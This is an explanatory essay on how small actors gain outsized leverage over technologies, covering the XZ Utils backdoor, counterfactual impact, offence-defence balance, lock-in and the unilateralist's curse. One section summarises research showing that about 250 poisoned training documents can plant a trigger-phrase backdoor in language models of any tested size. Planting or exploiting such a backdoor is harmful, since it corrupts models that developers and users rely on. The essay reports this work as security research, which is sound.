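# How small actors gain outsized leverage over powerful technologies, and whom that leverage favours

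## What does it mean for a small actor to have outsized leverage?

Small actors sometimes change what happens with a powerful technology far more than their money or staff would suggest. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins on some Linux installations had become about half a second slower. He found that someone had hidden a backdoor (a secret way in) inside XZ Utils, a data-compression package that many Linux systems use. He raised the alarm before the sabotaged versions had reached many machines beyond those running pre-release software.

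In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), his warning to a public mailing list, Freund reported that a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. He added that he was not a security researcher. The attacker may also have been one person. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" had become a maintainer of XZ and, as LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* explains, used that access to insert code that would let an attacker run any program on an affected server. The preparation took years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*.

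### Effect divided by resources

"Asymmetric leverage" is not an established term. The Star's *Who really has the cards?* (2026) credits small powers and groups with "asymmetric advantages" in war, while Axios' *The age of AI asymmetry* (2026) praises small business teams with "AI leverage", a different concept. Strategists have their own theory of asymmetry, which the Australian Army Research Centre traces to the 1970s and Andrew Mack's article on why big nations lose small wars. The Centre also describes later critics who asked when the theory stops being useful.

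A working definition therefore has to come first. Leverage is effect divided by resources spent:

leverage = (outcome with the actor − outcome without the actor) ÷ resources the actor spent

It is asymmetric when the effect on a technology's safety or progress is far larger than the actor's share of the resources involved. A team with 1% of a field's money that accounts for 1% of its progress has no asymmetric leverage, however good its work. If the same team accounts for a fifth of the progress, it has a great deal. (Where "far larger" begins is a matter of judgement.)

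Because of the subtraction, the formula measures a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, borrows an example from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a true effect of fewer than 100 lives saved, because someone else would probably have taken the job. Often nobody knows how many fewer.

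The same doubt applies to Freund. Anyone could have noticed the slow logins, or the errors that the backdoor caused in valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults, and somebody else might have followed them up a week later. But the saboteur had already released a second version that tried to remove the valgrind errors, so the clues may have been getting harder to spot. Freund's effect is the damage the backdoor would have done between his discovery and the next person's, which could be very little or enormous. Most claims about leverage depend on this kind of estimate.

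The estimate should also include other people's reactions. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million distributing bed nets and that the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 because of AMF's commitment. Without AMF, Gates would have spent that money on something else. AMF should therefore be credited with $1.4 million of nets, minus the good that the $400,000 would have done elsewhere. Removing AMF from the comparison but leaving Gates's $400,000 in place would wrongly credit AMF with only its own million. If the alternative was nine-tenths as good per dollar, AMF's million bought the equivalent of $1.04 million of nets, and nearly all of the apparent leverage disappears. The example is a reason to be careful when fundraisers use "leverage" to mean drawing in other people's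 money.

The counterfactual effects of individual people need not sum to what they achieved together. If two people are each indispensable to a result, each one's counterfactual effect is the whole result, and the sum is twice what happened. Freund had such help from Florian Weimer, who first extracted the injected code in isolation, and Vegard Nossum, who wrote a script to detect vulnerable machines. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* extends the point to support staff: the researchers behind the COVID-19 Recovery Trial might have saved over a million lives, so their secretary probably did more good than most people ever will. The Shapley value, a tool from cooperative game theory, divides credit so that the shares sum to the total. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined, which gives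 two indispensable people half each. It is a better rule for sharing credit, but the plain counterfactual is still the right test of whether an actor changed anything.

"Small" is also relative. A small actor may be a person, a small team or organisation, a modest funder or a small state, and it is small compared with the others who shape the same outcome. Singapore's government is huge compared with a start-up but small compared with that of the United States. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes small states as using AI to secure autonomy and expand their influence while they depend on larger powers for security, markets and technology. Their leverage can be real but fragile. Freund worked for one of the world's largest companies, but he counts as a small actor here because the discovery took one curious engineer a few weeks.

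### Cost, size and direction

People who call a technology "asymmetric" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

Small actors sometimes have outsized leverage because an attack is cheaper than the defence against it. The Star reports that in 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard used Shahed-136 drones, priced at $35,000 each, to knock two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates offline, which disrupted banking across the Gulf. Earlier, Hamas had built small rockets out of old piping and unexploded bombs, and Israel had to stop them with interceptors that cost $40,000 to $50,000 each. Axios describes American forces shooting down cheap drones with $3 million missiles, each about 85 times The Star's price for a Shahed.

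These figures mix two comparisons. The interceptor cases compare the price of an attack with the price of stopping it, whereas the data-centre case compares the price of an attack with the damage it does. Neither ratio determines who wins, because a $3 million missile that saves a power station is worth its price, and a rich defender can pay 85 to one for quite a while. Repeated attacks are harder to withstand, especially when, as Axios notes, each missile takes years to build.

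Small-actor leverage means that a small actor changes a large system, which is separate from whether attack is cheaper than defence. The Revolutionary Guard is an arm of a sizeable state, so its drones are a better example of cheap attack than of small-actor leverage. The XZ affair is a better example of small-actor leverage, because one person altered the security of a package used around the world. The attack, if anything, took more time than the defence, since the attacker spent years and Freund spent weeks. Axios's claim that 15 people can now do what 150 did needs more evidence before it counts as an example of either. Even if it is true, a team that does ten times the work inside a firm may not have affected anything larger than the firm.

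The remaining sense is direction, where a tool works better for good ends than for bad ones. The idea comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who asks in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) why anyone should bother with reasoned debate when rhetoric and force are quicker. Alexander calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for whoever uses it. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler moved crowds with it. A side that relies on symmetric weapons should expect to win about half the time, through luck or better film-makers. He argues that logical debate, under good conditions, instead favours the side that is right, because that side can bring stronger evidence.

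Alexander concedes that debate is slow, works one person at a time and needs good faith on both sides, and that the ideal conditions for it may never occur. He would still use symmetric weapons where the other side does. He argues for patience on the grounds that a small bias towards truth accumulates while luck cancels out, and that small shifts can matter. He reckons that persuading 2% of people would have flipped three of the previous four American presidential elections. He also has some evidence that facts can persuade people. Researchers who had disagreed over whether corrections backfire ran a joint study and found that they generally do not. That result falls far short of showing that truth wins in the end.

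The main reply is that a weapon can be asymmetric without favouring the right side. Ravid's entry *Asymmetric Weapons* on the forum LessWrong defines the term as a weapon inherently more powerful for one side, and credits Davis Kingsley with the warning that the favoured side may be the bad one. Possible examples include television advertising, which favours people with money, shouting, which favours loud people, and long bureaucratic procedures, which favour people with spare time. Violence itself may favour the ruthless. Against that last example, big armies need large-scale cooperation and industry, and the fascist powers lost the Second World War, though only to a coalition with far greater manpower and production.

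In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), an audio version of his follow-up essay, Alexander asks whether rational debate inherently leads people astray on some issues. The idea came from a book on cultural evolution, the process by which customs can come to work well without anyone being able to say why. If he is right to worry, even rational debate, the standard example of a weapon that favours the good, needs checking case by case.

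Dan, a commenter from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, extends the idea from weapons to tools in general. While a productivity trick helps people get more done whatever they are doing, he suggests that a rationality technique helps them get more done where that is a good idea. Most technologies would not be this selective.

### Tools that serve both sides

Technologies that people can use for beneficial or harmful purposes are *dual-use*. For example, a program that finds flaws in software is dual-use because the software's owner can repair the flaws and an intruder can exploit them. A technology can be dual-use regardless of which purpose it helps more.

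Knowledge can also be dual-use, and whether publishing it helps defenders more than attackers seems to depend on the field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) sets out the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between open-source software and military affairs. Swire argues that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and news of them prompts programmers to fix them. By contrast, an army gains little by publishing a map of its minefields. Freund's disclosure fits Swire's account of software, although he alerted Linux distributors before he told the public.

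AI models are dual-use on a large scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A small actor's leverage from such a model depends heavily on the terms of access. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run. A model can be both. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and people who could never have paid for the training can run the model on their own machines for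 any purpose.

### Attackers, defenders and everyone else

Leverage may benefit offence, defence or society at large. The usual way to compare offence with defence is the *offence-defence balance*, which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They insist that a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so it makes little sense to ask whether drones favour attack without saying whose drones, against what. (Their formal model, which tracks how the balance shifts as both sides invest more, is a separate matter.)

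In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is three to one, which favours the defender. They were answering critics who complained that the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured. Writers still define it differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists stability, extent of damage, vulnerability and difficulty among the meanings in use. It also questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead, since the aim in either case is to push further towards defence.

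That advice is sensible when the defenders are hospitals and ordinary computer users, but not in every case, because a defender can be in the wrong. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe in passing that an invading force may be after conquest or liberation. On the Normandy beaches in June 1944, the defenders were German troops occupying France. Bunkers, mines and machine guns favoured them, and better ones would have prolonged the occupation. A technology that makes an oppressive government harder to dislodge also favours defence, and it harms the people living under that government. Defence is only one of three criteria in d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme of "defensive, decentralised and democratic" acceleration of technology.

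Predictions about who will benefit also deserve some suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe note that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence; years of trench warfare followed. There are already arguments both ways about whom autonomous weapons will favour. *from sling and stone to autonomous drone* acknowledges that cheap swarms could help poorer actors, but notes that the same systems could let rich governments fight insurgents with fewer troops and watch whole conflict zones.

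Even for states, a shift towards defence is not always an improvement. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, since a modest army is enough to keep the peace. They do worse when offence has a strong advantage, because war is likely, though the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. They do worst in between, where they must spend very heavily on arms to deter attack. A partial shift from a strong offensive advantage towards defence can therefore leave both states worse off. The model measures the welfare of states, whose people may fare badly even when the state does well.

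## Why can one small contribution decide a large outcome?

A small contribution can decide a large outcome only if something multiplies it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia for a touch of home and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, cite this as a case where acting alone clearly turned out badly.

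Thomas Austin paid for the first rabbits he released in Australia, and they then multiplied at no further cost to him. Software, designs and written instructions are even easier to copy. The author does the work once, so the effect depends on how many people use the copies and hardly at all on how much work the first one took. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. No government could then recall the information, though a reader who wanted a bomb still needed the materials and a great deal of engineering.

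Easy copying creates leverage only when people want the copies, and most files on the internet have few readers. Easy copying also helps whoever repairs a software flaw, because the fix is as easy to copy as the flaw was. But people still have to install the fix, and the flaw is already on their machines.

### A part that many systems share

Whoever writes a shared component does not have to find users for it. Few of the people running XZ Utils, where Freund found the backdoor, had chosen it, because it came with their Linux system. As Freund explained in his warning, OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, does not itself use XZ. But Debian and several other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and supervises other programs, and systemd's library depended on XZ's. A change to a compression tool could therefore affect who could log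 in to a server.

For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ with little help. In June 2022, after people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress, he replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He also told the list that "Jia Tan", who had been sending patches since 2021, might take on a bigger role. Some of the accounts that complained and pressed him to bring in another maintainer had almost no history elsewhere. Many people now suspect that the attacker ran them, though nobody has proved it.

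The first sabotaged version, 5.6.0, came out in late February 2024, and 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), most of the malicious code was in two compressed files disguised as test data. Another piece was in the release archives that distributions download but not in the public repository, so someone reading the repository would have noticed nothing wrong.

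Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to XZ itself. He considered whether an intruder had taken over the contributor's computer, but thought this less likely because the contributor had discussed the supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists. Ivan Delalande (2024) replied the same day that he hoped a recent series of Linux kernel patches involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. Many people suspect a government because of the attacker's patience, but this is weak evidence.

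The attacker's preparation got the code into some distributions for about five weeks. The news site Linux Compatible noted that these were mostly very new or "rolling", meaning that they take in new versions continuously. If the code had gone unnoticed until the next stable versions of the big distributions, the same work could have given the attacker access to a great many servers. The shared component also made the fix easier, since a handful of distributions could protect their users by replacing one package. Paying for a second maintainer might have prevented the attack, although a patient attacker could also have applied for that job.

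### Early choices that stick

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, where a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models people choosing between rival technologies that each improve with adoption. Small chance events can lock the economy into one of them, which need not be the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to change the result.

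A simplified example shows when one user's choice can decide the outcome. Suppose new users arrive in random order, half preferring technology A by two points and half preferring B by two points. Each user a technology already has adds one point to its value. While neither technology is more than two users ahead, people follow their own tastes. Once A is three users ahead, its popularity outweighs the taste for B, and every later user chooses A.

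On average, the market locks in to one technology after only nine users. Each early user's choice between A and B changes A's chance of winning by 33 percentage points, while the millionth user's choice has no effect. Intervention also gets more expensive with time. A subsidy of a few points could tip the market at the start, but once A is 1,000 users ahead, it would take almost 1,000 points to persuade even someone who prefers B to choose it.

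Real early adopters rarely know that they are in this position. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) lists unpredictability among the features of such markets, because knowing supply and demand is not enough to forecast the winner. Someone who tries to shape ten young technologies may therefore greatly influence one and waste their effort on the other nine. Lock-in is also easy to claim in hindsight. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* mentions Facebook's victory over Myspace and says that a winner may owe its position partly to chance. But nobody can show that the loser would have served people better without knowing how it would have developed with a billion users.

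### How contributions combine

The effect of one contribution also depends on how it combines with everybody else's. Economists had usually assumed that people's contributions to a public good (something everyone benefits from, whether or not they helped to provide it) simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities. If X is the amount available to everyone and x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions, the rules are:

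- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest contribution
- best shot: X = the largest contribution

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and explains them with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work counts. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only the laziest builder's section matters. If there are several walls and the attackers must get over the highest, only the best wall matters. The first working vaccine is a best-shot outcome, and keeping a dangerous pathogen contained is a weakest-link outcome. Many real cases are mixed, and *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two new rules as extremes with milder versions in between.

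If 20 laboratories work independently and each has a 5% chance of finding a fix for a dangerous flaw, the chance that they all fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of leaking something dangerous, the chance of at least one leak is also 64%. If the outcome instead depends on the sum of 20 equal efforts, each laboratory contributes 5% of it.

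No single laboratory is indispensable, since closing one would lower the chance of a fix only from 64% to 62%. In about 41% of the cases where a fix is found, more than one laboratory finds it, so a successful laboratory may be less decisive than it looks afterwards. If all 20 rely on the same mistaken theory, their failures are no longer independent and the chance of a fix could be much nearer 5%.

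One actor can achieve more by improving under the best-shot rule than under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, a laboratory that raises its own chance of finding the fix from 5% to 90% raises the group's chance to 96%. Under the weakest-link rule, a laboratory that makes itself leak-proof lowers the group's risk only to 62%. To get that risk below 10%, all 20 laboratories would have to cut their own risk to about 0.5%. The XZ affair involved both rules, since it took only one untrustworthy maintainer to let the backdoor in and one curious engineer to find it.

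The arithmetic is the same for good and harm, so the result depends on which rule applies and whether anybody can undo the act. A leaked password is useless once its owner changes it, but nobody can recall a leaked recipe for a pathogen. If each of the 20 laboratories has an independent 5% risk of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 95%. The same arithmetic underlies the worry that mass harm becomes more likely as more people gain the means to cause it, though it doesn't show how many people would want to.

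All of this assumes that everyone tries, but people have reasons not to. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and more severely under the best-shot rule. Someone who slacks under the weakest-link rule lowers their own result too, whereas under the best-shot rule each person can hope that somebody else will do the job. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with people who contributed in turn, and found that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. So where one success would be enough and everybody is waiting for someone else, a small actor who does not wait may have a large counterfactual effect.

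Varian's model predicts who will do the work by assuming that each person weighs the value they get from a reliable system against the burden of their own effort. Under total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to burden does everything and the others free ride, which fairly describes Collin and the companies that used XZ. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is, because nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person. Adding people whose burdens differ therefore makes a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If everyone is identical, adding people doesn't change reliability in either case.

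### When dilution fails

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, and a hostile person could have written some of it. Earlier researchers wrongly assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the text to plant a backdoor. If that were true, adding more training text would help protect the model by diluting the attacker's contribution.

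Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They planted a fixed number of malicious documents in the training text, then checked whether a model produced gibberish when given a trigger phrase but behaved normally without it.

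The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, the share in one earlier study, an attacker would have had to supply about 260 million tokens (pieces of words) for the largest models instead of 420,000. The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their percentage in tests of a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and in attacks on fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

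The result has limits. A model with 13 billion parameters is almost certainly much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model carry out a complicated task might need more documents. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in some tests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do before release. Defenders can also inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted. The experiments are good evidence that dilution alone is a poor defence, but they did not involve sabotaging a commercial product.

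### When any one of many can act

Well-meaning people can also cause a weakest-link failure when they disagree. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one believes publication would help people develop defences and mentions the discovery at a conference. This is an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, the tendency for a harmful action to happen when any one of many well-meaning people can take it on their own judgement.

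In their model, N people can each take an action whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F gives the probability that an error falls below a particular size, then:

chance that at least one person acts = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 97% with 20.

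Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the action's value as often as they overestimate it. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth. But the most optimistic person decides whether the action is taken, and that person's estimate tends to be further off in a larger group. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

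If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic person decides the outcome. When a good action has V = +1 and any of five people can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly does. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests. Requiring unanimity protects people from a rash release but also blocks more good ideas.

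Real cases are harder to classify. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox virus. The pharmaceutical company Tonix funded the work, which aimed at a safer smallpox vaccine (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). Two leading journals rejected the paper before a third published it. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The sequence fits the pattern if the first two journals thought publication too dangerous, but not if they merely found the science uninteresting.

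As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The obvious way to do this is to share evidence and talk, but that may be impossible when the evidence is itself dangerous. People can also discount their own enthusiasm. If V is as likely to be positive as negative and varies as much as the errors do, each person in a group of two should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each person in a group of four only when it exceeds 1. Or people can keep their opinions but defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote when deciding what to do. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar the following year could agree on guidelines.

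The unilateralist's curse depends on people failing to consider why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that one person's decision to publish matters only if everyone else stays silent, and their silence is evidence that publishing is a bad idea. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever their own judgement, silence is no longer evidence of anything. The post proposes that people who favour publication publish only some of the time. If there are 15 people, each right 75% of the time, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, each person who favours publication should publish about 15% of the time.

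By the post's formulas, this reduces the chance that a harmful paper appears from 99% to about 43%, but creates about an 18% chance that a good paper never appears. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so asking the others works much better than reasoning alone, however cleverly.

Another objection is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries, and following the principle would apparently have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War. Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as examples and argues that fear of punishment and ordinary deference already discourage people from acting alone.

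Such lists are weak evidence about how unilateral action usually turns out, because people remember the successes. But the objection still undermines the idea that everyone should always be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if existing pressures already stop too many people from acting, the curse may bring the amount of action closer to the right level. A commenter on the post notes that some of the examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Tubman and slaveholders had different aims, rather than different estimates of the same thing. Even when people share an aim, someone has to decide who gets a vote, and officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted differently from the public.

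In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory and asks where it matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong would reserve extra caution for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society lacks such protection. In the 1920s, for example, no government was equipped to catch the harm from leaded petrol. He also thinks a large technology company should usually worry more than a small one, because regulators will find it harder to withdraw a harmful product that millions of people already like.

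## When both sides get stronger, who gains, attacker or defender?

A dual-use tool, such as a program that finds software flaws, can strengthen attackers and defenders at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects often don't cancel out, even when both sides improve equally. In their models, equal growth tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

### Two measures of the balance

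Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a *contest success function*, which gives the result an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and E[S] is the attacker's average success. Success may mean land captured, missiles that hit a ship, or whether the attacker wins. Investment may mean money, troops or hours of work.

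Older definitions of the offence-defence balance allow less for the effects of scale. The definition by Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, implies a fixed ratio of attacker to defender spending, so an attacker who needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defences would need $6 million to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this by tying their ratio to the forces a defender has deployed, but they still treat an attack as certain to succeed or certain to fail.

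Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for both scale and chance with two measures:

- *ratio-for-success*: D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success
- *success-from-a-ratio*: the attacker's expected success when D is a fixed multiple of A

On either measure, a higher value means attack is easier. They call it *offensive scaling* when the value rises as both sides invest more, *defensive scaling* when it falls, and *offensive-then-defensive scaling* when it rises and then falls.

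When both sides spend more, the defender can gain. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers only half a border, so doubling the wall's length may much more than double its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost of extending it, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

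Technology can also shift the balance by creating a new kind of conflict, as computers did, or by changing what a given force can achieve, as machine guns did. Garfinkel and Dafoe think analysts have neglected the simpler case where technology gives both sides more of what they already have. They expect this case to matter more with AI, because another copy of a program costs so little.

### Ten flaws

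Their model of hacking concerns *zero-days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them do not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. In the model:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

N is the total number of flaws in the defender's systems, and S is the number of zero-days the attacker acquires. A and D are the attacker's and defender's effort in looking for flaws, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The "defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing the flaws. "Min" means the smaller of two numbers, and the formula uses it because nobody can find more flaws than exist. The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share the defender has missed.

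With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days, flaws the defender doesn't know about. The attacker does best when each side finds half of all the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender already knows about most of what the attacker finds.

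The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort needed for success follows the same path. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender's one, but only two against a defender's five. Against nine, the attacker needs ten units, which means finding every flaw. If the defender's effort exceeds nine, the attacker can't expect to find a zero-day however much it searches.

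Averages can make the defender's position look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one way in. Suppose each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort allows. When both find five, the attacker has at least one zero-day 99.6% of the time. When both find nine, the attacker has almost two-thirds fewer zero-days on average, but still has at least one 90% of the time. If one zero-day is enough for an attack, most of the benefit to the defender comes only when there is almost nothing left to find.

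Who gains also depends heavily on the total number of flaws, which nobody can count directly. If a system has 1,000 flaws instead of ten, raising effort on both sides from five to ten raises the expected number of zero-days from 4.98 to 9.9. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from hunting for flaws because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. The most sophisticated study that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported him, though not conclusively. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model agrees with Rescorla when the defender finds a tiny share of the flaws, but disagrees once the defender finds most of them.

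### A small attacker with a better tool

Suppose an attacker puts in one unit of effort and a defender puts in five. If there are ten flaws to find, the attacker can expect 0.5 zero-days. If a new tool doubles both sides' effort, the defender finds all ten flaws and the attacker gets no zero-days. But if only the attacker gets a tool, and it quadruples the attacker's effort, the expected number rises to 2.0, even though the attacker still puts in less effort than the defender.

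A small attacker finds fewer flaws than a large one, but each flaw it finds is just as likely to be usable. If the defender has found half the flaws, each flaw an attacker finds has a 50% chance of being usable. Ten independent attackers who each find one flaw would therefore have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one zero-day between them, so a defender who faces many attackers cannot rely on each one being weak.

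By the formula, a tool that doubles both sides' effort reduces the attacker's expected zero-days only if the defender has already found more than a third of the flaws. If the defender starts with two units of effort instead of five, doubling both sides' effort raises a small attacker's expected zero-days from 0.8 to 1.2. Doubling it again brings the number back to 0.8. A tool that will eventually make software safer could therefore make it less safe for a while, even if everyone gets it on the same day.

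### Where the pattern should hold

Garfinkel and Dafoe extend the model to any attack that could come at many points, such as flaws in a program or stretches of a border. Each side can cover each point up to some limit. Equal growth will help the attacker first and the defender later if four conditions hold:

- *Local defence superiority*: an attack on a point that the defender has fully covered achieves almost nothing.
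- *Defensive saturation*: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does and to gain something there.
- *Aggregative success*: the attack as a whole gains something if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

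These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the pattern could also appear where one of them fails.

Their model of a ground invasion meets all four. Suppose a front has ten points, each side can usefully put at most one unit of troops at each, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker meets only a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With five on each side, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can bring no more than one.

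Stephen Biddle and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1991 study using a much more complex model of ground combat. Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply it to Normandy in 1944, where Allied deception made the Germans spread their troops across many possible landing sites. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended each site more comfortably, and if both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims. The example illustrates the mechanism, but these alternatives can't be tested.

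Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model in which A missiles attack a ship and the defender shares D interceptors equally among them. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and a missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship, then:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile, a missile that isn't intercepted has an 80% chance of hitting its target, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Ten missiles would then score two hits on average, and 100 would score 20. To keep the average at two or below against 100 missiles, the defender would need six interceptors for each, or 600 in all. The defender would therefore need 30 times as many interceptors to counter ten times as many missiles.

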